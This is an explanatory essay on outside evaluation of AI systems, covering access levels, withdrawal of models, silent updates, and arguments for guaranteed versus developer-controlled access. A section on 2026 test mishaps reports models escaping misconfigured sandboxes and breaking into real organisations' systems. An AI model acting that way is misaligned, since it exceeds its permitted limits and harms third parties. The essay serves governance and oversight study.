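# Withdrawing AI systems from outside testing, and the case for external access

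## How outsiders test AI systems, and how a system can be put out of their reach

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI systems, and people outside those companies test the systems for dangerous abilities, hidden faults and weak safeguards. This testing depends on access. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds a system, usually runs it on computers it controls. The developer can therefore move the system, close a tester's account, or delete the system along with the records of how it behaved. Withdrawal means any step that takes a system out of an outside tester's reach. People disagree about who should control access. Some want it guaranteed for independent testers, some would leave the decision to developers, and others want national governments to test first.

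### The model, the system and the switch

A model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can turn a request into a useful answer, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight", and they cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and outsiders send requests through an API (application programming interface), which passes each request to the developer's computers and returns the answer. The provider of a closed model still "retains complete authority over the model", as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) puts it. It can retrain or replace the model without notice, and even when it announces an update, outsiders cannot be sure they will be able to use the old version again.

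People who use a chatbot interact with more than the model's weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported Royal United Services Institute paper, uses the word "system" only for a model built into an application, with its interface, data connections and safety filters. The developer typically adds standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block certain requests or answers, tools such as web search, and settings such as how much computation to spend on an answer. Any of these can change without a change to the weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) therefore treats an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a change to the deployed system. It adds that a developer's chatbot and API may differ in version, instructions or filters even when both carry the same model name.

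### Why a test result belongs to one version

An early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), found that GPT-4's performance on a set of eight tasks changed considerably over time, sometimes for the worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a fall in the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly, from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. A stray line of formatting can stop a program from running, so the fall does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the March result no longer described the June service. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials, and traced a large jump in one model's error to a single undocumented API update in November 2024.

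The software around a model can also affect its test results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both on their own and inside three kinds of controlling program, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the programs barely changed the average score. The third, which splits a task into pieces, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the replies, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Its effect varied by model. On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower inside this program, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. These changes arose partly because the program dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the questions on. The results are therefore poor evidence that controlling software makes models unsafe, but good evidence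 that a score from one configuration can't be applied to another without a new test.

A tester needs to know exactly which version of a model answered, but the model's name often does not identify the version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) contrasts "gpt-4o", an alias that the provider can point at newer versions, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to one fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that the alias "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

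Outsiders must trust the provider that a dated model name still refers to the same system. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names and seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Anthropic came closest, since it named a fixed version that outsiders could call, although some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest results from several internal versions. One rater scored the companies from public material and a co-author audited the evidence, so the study covers what companies disclose but not the records they keep internally. Letting outsiders verify a system's identity seems technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content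 hash, a short code computed from the files themselves, and anyone who noted the code can later check that nothing has changed.

### Who does the testing, and how much they can see

Some outside evaluators work by arrangement with developers. METR measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend), and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Government bodies also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Other researchers test models uninvited, by questioning them through ordinary user accounts.

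*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A select few had earlier or deeper access. They usually worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

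Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers inspect and alter the model's internal workings, including its activations (the signals inside the network as it computes) and gradients (which show how a change in the weights would change the output). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that this depth is only one part of access, and that evaluators also need time and information about the model. They propose access levels that combine all three, each including everything in the level before it.

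| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Requests and answers; the model's raw written reasoning; checkpoints (copies saved during training); versions without safety training; filters on or off | Topics in the training data; system prompt; safeguards and their performance; the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
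| AL2 (grey-box) | Word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; filter responses; further training on the tester's data | Tool and run-time settings; detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients; training towards an objective of the tester's choosing; direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

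Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it requires a good deal. Its 20 business days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At the other end of the scale, as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The meanings of the labels are not yet settled. Hurel and colleagues use the same labels but place raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2, so an agreement to provide "AL1 access" still has to list what the tester will get.

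Outsiders can't answer some questions by testing a model, however deep their access to it. If a test shows that a model helped with a cyberattack, they still won't know whether anyone at the company had seen this before, or who approved the release anyway. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff. The fullest version of this access is given to an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

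Such access also helps with a problem that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Besides its flagship model, a developer usually keeps checkpoints, research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean test result on the flagship may be weak evidence about the others.

### Relocation, revocation and removal

Relocation means moving an AI system, or its testing and use, to a place, jurisdiction or internal setting where an outside evaluator cannot access it. For example, a developer might let a university group test a new coding model, then close the public service and run the model only for its own engineers, on a network where the group has no account.

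Suppose instead that the model stays on sale. In its second week, the group notices that the model sometimes deletes files it should have left alone, and the following Monday its login no longer works. This is revocation, which means ending or narrowing access that an evaluator already had. It would also be revocation if the login still worked but the group could no longer see the model's reasoning.

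In a third version of the story, the developer launches a successor, deletes the old model's weights and lets the usage logs expire after ninety days. This is called removal, a term that also covers milder steps, such as retiring a model or closing off access to it. Removal can also be partial. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September.

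Outside testing loses different things in each case. The most basic is the assurance that the system examined is the system in use, which Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody. Relocation damages this assurance most directly, because the outside group's findings concern a public version, while the engineers may be running one with different filters and broader permissions. After a revocation, the findings hold for the last day of access and become less reliable with every update. After a removal, the question becomes which version was running on the day something went wrong. Even when testing is undisturbed, Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the 20 days before release that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

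Repeating a test is hard even with full access, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same request and the tester has to compare rates over many runs. The tester also needs the same version of the model. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, observe that developers often replace hosted models without notice, and that independent replication depends on continued access to a model after it has been replaced. After a relocation or a revocation, someone can still rerun the test, though perhaps only the developer, but no one can after a removal that leaves no copy of the weights. Many researchers also use one model to grade the answers of another, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that earlier results can become impossible to reproduce if the provider retires the grading model.

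Revoking access mostly hurts follow-up testing. A first finding tends to be odd behavior with several possible causes. If a model deleted some files, for example, it could have misread the instruction, followed a hidden prompt or run into a bug in the test. Evaluators need a second round of tests, designed around the first, to find the cause, and a third to check whether the developer's fix worked. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, so when access ends early, evaluators tend to be left with suspicions they can't confirm.

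Withdrawing a system also makes it harder to assign responsibility for harm, which depends on records more than on the model. The fault may lie with the developer, a company that built a product on the model, the firm that hosted it, or the user. Reuel and colleagues note that user logs and audit trails may affect the outcome of a court case. A developer that keeps the weights and loses the logs can show what the model is capable of, but will struggle to show what it did in a particular case and on whose instructions. Relocating a system adds a legal difficulty, because the records may then be held by another company or fall under another country's law.

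### What silence adds

A withdrawal may leave no public trace unless the developer announces it. An announcement gives outsiders a date, usually a reason, and a company to ask about both. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published safety reports sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and that some evaluators go unnamed. If such an evaluator spends a week on an internal model, the developer shelves the model, and neither says anything, the public record is the same as if no outsider had ever tested it. Anyone who finds no report cannot tell whether testing never happened, happened and stayed confidential, or stopped halfway.

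Even testers may not notice that a model has been replaced. Groq, another hosting company, automatically redirects requests for some older model names to newer models. Groq documents this, but if a provider does it without saying so, a tester's program keeps receiving answers with no error message. Someone who asks the service the same questions every day might see its behaviour shift. But outsiders can't tell directly whether the model changed or something around it did, as Abraham and Bucknall concede about their own method.

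Many withdrawals have ordinary reasons. An old model takes up hardware and staff time, and Reuel and colleagues mention that developers may also have to maintain compatible hardware and software for it. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault may be right to switch the system off at once, even if that interrupts outside tests. Developers also have security reasons to narrow access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a version without safety training would be useful to a criminal who obtained a tester's password. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside evaluation and favour time-limited access. By that standard, a login that expires on an agreed date is good practice. It is also a revocation, and people who have not seen the contract cannot tell it from one that followed an unwelcome finding.

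## The case for guaranteed outside access

AI developers usually decide who may test their systems, and people who favour guaranteed access want someone else to make that decision. They want qualified outside evaluators to be able to examine the most capable systems on terms that a developer can't cancel because it dislikes the results.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared AI audits with thirteen audit schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to company accounts. All thirteen gave auditors some way to see confidential material. AI auditors struggled to get such access, which Raji and colleagues call "the most significant vulnerability of the current AI audit ecosystem". Anderljung and colleagues (2023) argued for outside scrutiny of advanced AI models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite both works for the claim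 that test results are credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently of developers. Brundage and colleagues ask for "deep, secure access to non-public information" at the companies with the most capable models.

These proposals for guaranteed access come with conditions. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor who sells a company's information to a competitor, or handles it carelessly, could lose their credentials. Under their scheme, a professional body would set the rules for this, rather than the company being audited. They leave open whether the change should come through legislation or self-regulation.

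### Why developers might report selectively

A developer earns money when it releases a system, and a bad test result can delay the release. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. This puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. It can distort the public record even if nobody lies, because a company can choose which tests to run and which results to mention.

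Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies selling AI play a major part in designing and promoting evaluations, and that the same evaluations serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that testing was voluntary and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. It warned that policy proposals at the time would still let companies choose which evaluations to conduct.

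The best-documented examples come from older and simpler products. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an outside audit. Raji and colleagues report that the auditor reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue announced the results itself and required anyone who wanted to read them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, involved a similar charge that developers had tested private versions and published only the best scores.

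There is less evidence that the leading AI developers suppress what outside evaluators find. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely lets a reader judge "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", but this doesn't establish that any were. They also give examples of voluntary access working well, in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and the developers dealt with them. So the argument from selective reporting rests mostly on developers' incentives and on how companies in other industries have acted under similar incentives.

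### What a quiet withdrawal does to the public record

In a hypothetical example, outsiders test 100 systems, 30 of which have a serious flaw. The testers find 24 of the 30 and never raise a false alarm. If they publish everything, 76 systems have no bad report, and 6 of those (about 8%) are flawed.

Now suppose developers anticipate the results and quietly prevent 12 of the 24 bad reports by ending the evaluator's access. The public then sees 88 systems with no bad report, of which 18 (20%) are flawed. Although the systems and tests haven't changed, a customer who relies on a clean record is more than twice as likely as before to choose a flawed system.

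Finally, suppose developers must announce every withdrawal, and they also withdraw 8 unflawed systems for security reasons. Outsiders can now tell the 20 withdrawn systems from the rest, and 12 of the 20 (60%) are flawed.

| What the public can see | Systems | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals: no bad report | 76 | 6 | 8% |
| Quiet withdrawals: no bad report | 88 | 18 | 20% |
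| Announced withdrawals: withdrawn | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Announced withdrawals: no bad report and not withdrawn | 68 | 6 | 9% |

An announced withdrawal is therefore evidence of a flaw, but not proof, since 8 of the 20 withdrawn systems are sound. The strength of the evidence depends on how often developers withdraw each kind of system. They withdraw 12 of the 30 flawed systems (40%) and 8 of the 70 sound ones (about 11%), so a flawed system is 3.5 times as likely to be withdrawn. The odds of a flaw before testing were 30 to 70. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 105 to 70, or a 60% probability of a flaw.

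If developers had ordinary reasons to withdraw 28 sound systems instead of 8, they would withdraw 40% of sound and flawed systems alike, and a withdrawal would leave the chance of a flaw at 30%, the same as before any testing. Verifying developers' reasons would make the remaining withdrawals more informative. If an independent body could confirm the security reasons for 6 of the original 8, then 12 of the 14 unexplained withdrawals (86%) would involve a flawed system. An honest developer with a good reason to withdraw a system would therefore benefit from having someone verify that reason.

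Raji and colleagues propose a register of audit results, open to the public or to vetted applicants, partly so that companies can't use confidentiality agreements or pre-publication review to suppress findings. To do what the table's last two rows describe, the register would have to list abandoned tests as well as finished ones.

### What evaluators dare to say

Announcing withdrawals doesn't help if an evaluator softens its report to keep its access. Suppose testers in the example tone down 4 of the 12 bad reports that would still have come out. With quiet withdrawals, 22 of the 92 systems without a bad report are then flawed (24%). If developers announce every withdrawal, 10 of the 72 apparently safe systems are still flawed (14%), and no notice will reveal them because their developers never withdrew them from testing. Supporters of guaranteed access can use this to argue that disclosure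 rules aren't enough, and that developers must lose the power to punish evaluators.

Meredith Whittaker argued in 2021 that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access, even when nobody censors them. Adan and colleagues, who draw on her work, studied twelve African evaluation projects. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the computers, data, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. That result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without risking access. It provides little evidence about whether anyone changed a finding.

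The other evidence is anecdotal. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an online critique of the field, describes evaluation staff who worried about losing API access if they spoke out, an example that one commenter singled out. Readers of *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, asked whether METR could say publicly that a developer had refused to give it a version of a released model that lacked certain safeguards. A METR employee who does not run evaluations guessed that METR would normally complain to the developer first and describe its access in the published report. The employee added that METR was "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level" and had editorial control over its work.

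Another commenter thought evaluators had a good reason to keep special access quiet, because other groups would pester the developer for the same thing and make it less willing to help. Someone else objected that a company can easily turn down such requests. Nobody in the exchange described a threat. The commenter who favoured silence wanted more outside access and was willing to give up some openness to get it.

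Evaluators do sometimes speak up. The same discussion mentions METR's public statement that OpenAI had given it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and a plain answer that Apollo Research did not have equivalent access to an Anthropic model. Dependence probably discourages some criticism, but how much is unclear from these sources.

### Why an unchecked claim deserves little weight

Suppose two developers each announce that they tested a system and found the risk acceptable, but one spent months on the tests and the other spent an afternoon. A customer who can't check either claim has no reason to pay more for the system that was tested for months. Brundage and colleagues warn that in such a market, careful developers bear higher costs while less cautious ones make similar claims more cheaply. On this argument, guaranteed access would benefit careful developers too.

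A developer's claims can still deserve some weight without outside testing, because a false statement may lead to a lawsuit or an embarrassing leak, and some claims are easy to disprove once customers start using the product. Claims about internal systems and rare failures are the hardest to rely on, because outsiders might wait years for contrary evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an auditor has to take on the company's word. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a legal guarantee of access would not let auditors rule out such deception today.

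A check can also improve behaviour before anyone finds a fault. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that people are far more likely to comply with tax law when banks and employers report their income than when they report it themselves. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. This also suggests that standards slipped when the inspectors left, so an evaluator who can return without the developer's permission has an advantage over one who gets a single appointment.

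### Parity between insiders and outsiders

*Model access for third-parties* goes further and calls for giving outside researchers access to the same models as a developer's own staff. Its main argument, which has little to do with auditing, is that AI will do a growing share of research, so safety groups with weaker models would fall behind. In an example based on a forecast of very rapid progress, the best internal model in February 2029 would speed up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older would give a 9-fold speed-up. The post says these figures probably overstate the gap.

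One commenter distinguishes using a model to get work done from studying the model itself. Studying it requires grey-box or white-box access, which ordinary users rarely get. A developer could give outsiders its best model as a research assistant without letting them examine it.

Even so, the two needs overlap. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers investigating a security incident at OpenAI had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If a developer's records are too long for people to read, an auditor with a weaker model than the developer's will probably miss more.

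### Inspectors who stay on site

The closest precedents for access that a company can't withdraw are in nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. It started the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators must give the inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Operators pay fees to the commission, but the commission chooses the inspectors and moves them to another site after several years.

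The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has long kept resident examiners at the largest of them. The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can appeal an examiner's conclusions, but it can't make the examiner leave.

Some of this carries over well. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a small corps of inspectors could cover them. Inspectors who were always present could also see systems that the public never uses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. An inspector who arrives for the final version would be too late for those. Apollo Research does this kind of work and has an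 interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't affect the point about timing.

The biggest difference is that resident inspectors are public officials with statutory powers, whereas METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that enter by agreement. The precedents therefore support state inspection more directly than a right of access for non-profits or academics. But Raji and colleagues give a reason not to rely on officials alone. The US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure demographic differences until an outside research group drew attention to the problem. Officials then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

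Inspectors also need standards to check against. A nuclear plant has a licence with detailed technical limits, and a bank has capital rules. AI developers have few comparable standards, so an inspector could watch a training run without knowing which results should stop it. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be copied to another data centre overnight, so inspectors would need a right of access to the model wherever it is held, not just to one office.

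The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, but bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential. An AI inspector that followed the banking model might prevent harm without adding anything to the public record.

Resident inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although resident inspectors had been at the plant for years. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from its London office while dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. A Senate subcommittee criticised the bank for withholding information and the examiners for failing to press for it.

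### "Access is not evidence"

Outside evaluators might learn very little even with full access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said in the same piece that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, because each added component adds new sources of variation. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and they propose replacing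 governing by benchmark with governing through inquiry.

Guaranteed access is worth less when the tests are weak. In the worked example, testers found 24 of the 30 flawed systems. When developers quietly stopped half of the bad reports, the share of flawed systems among those with no bad report rose from 8% to 20%. If testers find only 10 of the 30, that share is 22% (20 of 90) without any withdrawals and 26% (25 of 95) when developers stop half of the bad reports. Guaranteed access will not make AI safe without good tests, which are harder to achieve than access.

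Supporters can reply that evaluators can't improve their tests on systems they can't reach. They can also ask for access to settle particular claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what a company claims, what was tested, and whether the two match. For example, a high score on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, is often used to support inflated claims about reasoning in general. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators use their access to try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. If a company says that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, an evaluator can look for uses that the monitoring misses. Finding one would disprove the claim, but a search that found none would support it only if the evaluator had been free to look everywhere.

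That reply works better for some claims than for others. Checking whether a monitor covers all internal uses resembles an ordinary audit. But outside access can't verify a claim that a model will never deceive its users, because the field doesn't yet have a test for that.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge

Guaranteed access could still produce lenient reports if developers choose and pay the evaluators, as research on other industries suggests. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspection station tend to pick a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before.

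Mother Jones makes a similar charge about the outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026, reporting that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the arrangement it describes resembles a known failure. Raji and colleagues describe labour audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that missed several major violations. An analyst who reviewed the audits partly blamed managers, who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them.

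Guaranteed access would stop developers from threatening to lock evaluators out, but evaluators could still depend on them for fees, future jobs and friendships. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also call for research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies being audited. Raji and colleagues see advantages in having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. The randomised trial is unusually good evidence for a central fund, although nobody has tested one with AI developers.

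Familiarity is harder to address, because evaluators need it. An auditor may take months to understand a developer's systems, and by then may have become reluctant to embarrass the people who explained them. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on forcing auditors to rotate, which can bring a fresh look but also loses expertise. This trade-off becomes sharper with the longer and deeper access that supporters ask for. Raji and colleagues also allow that access may matter only when auditors are independent. In that case, guaranteed access would achieve little until it was settled who picks and pays the auditors.

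## The case for developer control of access

Developers that want the final say over access usually support outside testing in principle. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI called independent assessments critical to safety and said it had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But OpenAI decides how much access they get. By default, evaluators get models that are public or ready for release, with deeper access, such as a version that answers even harmful requests, when a test requires it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, took a similar position in its 2025 report on outside assessments. It would give evaluators "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they had shown they could protect it.

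The argument for leaving this decision to developers is partly about responsibility. If an outside tester loses a model or lets it cause damage, people will blame the company that built it, and often only that company can switch it off. If the developer couldn't remove an evaluator, it would be responsible for a risk it couldn't control.

### More people to steal from

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Each evaluator with access adds staff, laptops and passwords that a thief could target. If each evaluator independently had a 2% chance per year of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak per year would be about 18% with ten evaluators.

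Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks. One is model theft, which includes copying the weights and distillation, which means training an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. Another is capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. An intruder might also tamper with the model or bypass its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and logins that still work after they should have expired. They rate permission to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and ordinary questioning as a medium one. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous overall, because a hidden alteration could affect everyone who later uses the model.

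Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and base them on published research, reported incidents and consultation with experts. Few of their real-world examples involve an evaluator. The trade-secrets case they cite concerns a former Google employee, and OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models was about heavy use of its API. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop them from questioning a model that stays on the developer's computers.

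There is better evidence that criminals target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for public models through a poorly secured application that one of its researchers had put online. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. Nobody noticed because METR's evaluations normally use so much computing. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to the most capable models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to outsiders, but it believes the attackers never found them.

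Supporters of developer control can fairly point out that METR is one of the most experienced evaluators and still made two serious mistakes in one spring. But the stolen key worked only for public models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased and unsafeguarded models behind separate barriers, and the researcher whose key leaked had no access to them. This account comes from METR itself, although an outside security firm checked its findings about the theft. The incidents show that evaluators need good security and that dividing access can limit the damage when someone makes a mistake.

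### Trade secrets and personal data

A competitor can benefit from inside information without stealing a model. Knowing which training data worked, or which expensive experiments failed, might save it months. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as carrying a high risk of capability reconstruction. Such knowledge is harder to protect than model weights because people can remember it. A contract can forbid an evaluator from using what they learned when they later work for a rival, but the developer may struggle to prove a breach.

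One compromise is to let outsiders review a test instead of running it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a criminal retrained it. It shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks and changed its procedure in response to their comments. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the equipment or expertise to run such tests. But a reviewer has to trust that the developer carried out the test as described. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviews of methodology can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

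Developers may also restrict access to protect privacy, since training data may contain personal information and logs may contain conversations that customers never expected an auditor to read. Most tests require neither, so privacy is a better reason to withhold particular records than to refuse access altogether. Refusing grey-box access can even make privacy worse, because it prevents outsiders from checking whether the model leaks personal data. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe tests in which an evaluator tries to recover training examples from a model's behaviour. These tests need grey-box access but not the training data itself.

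Developers can easily claim trade secrecy, and outsiders can rarely check the claim. Evaluators can at least agree in advance on what trade secrecy covers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, accepts redactions that protect intellectual property but does not let developers use them to hide unfavourable findings.

### The test mishaps of 2026

Evaluators often need a version of a model without its usual filters to find out how it could help a determined criminal. Such a version is dangerous if they handle it carelessly. OpenAI points out that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity often use the same techniques, so a model that is useful for measuring the threat can also help attackers.

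After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of them its own models had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Irregular provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also lacked the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products, which it says would have blocked what they did. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

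OpenAI (2026) then reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test in Irregular's environment, again because of a misconfiguration. It also described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access and told them which simulated networks to attack. The institute found 19 events in which models went outside those limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. Meta disclosed a similar break-in by a model it was developing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that attributes the fault to an independent testing company.

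These incidents are the strongest evidence for developer control, because they involved real victims and, in Anthropic's case, the developer discovered the problem. But outsiders were not the only cause. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that checks by either of them could have prevented the incidents. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own internal test environments. Models had used some of them, though without compromising any outside system. A developer that excluded every outsider and ran the same tests itself would still have to contain the models.

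Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI concluded that outside testing should stop. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules, and by 31 August it had resumed external evaluations. By default, tests must run in a sealed environment with no internet access, and the evaluator must check the seal before each evaluation begins. Instructions must state what the model may not do, since a model that has only been told there is no internet may treat a real website as part of the test. Evaluators must also monitor tests as they happen and end any run that goes beyond the permitted limits. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. OpenAI promised to review how it approves high-risk tests and when it stops them, aiming to preserve independent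 evaluation.

The halt may have lasted more than five weeks, and in that time a developer could easily release a system before any outsider had tested its cyber abilities.

### The cost of keeping access open

Outside testing takes staff time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum says repeating a developer's tests in full imposes "real costs". Making the tests safer takes still more resources. OpenAI requires monitoring of training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. It estimates the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

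Old models are expensive to keep running even if hardly anyone uses them. A model that needs eight specialised chips, each rented for $3 an hour, would cost about $210,000 a year to keep available. A developer with dozens of old models therefore has a good reason to close some of them.

But closing a service is much cheaper to reverse than deleting the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and storage costs $23 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs about $550 a year. Running the model again for a one-week investigation would cost about $4,000 at the same chip price, plus the cost of restoring the software. An evaluator or a public fund could pay for that. So cost is a reason to retire old models on a published schedule, but it is little reason to destroy them and almost no reason to cut off an evaluator in the middle of a test.

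### What refusing access would prevent

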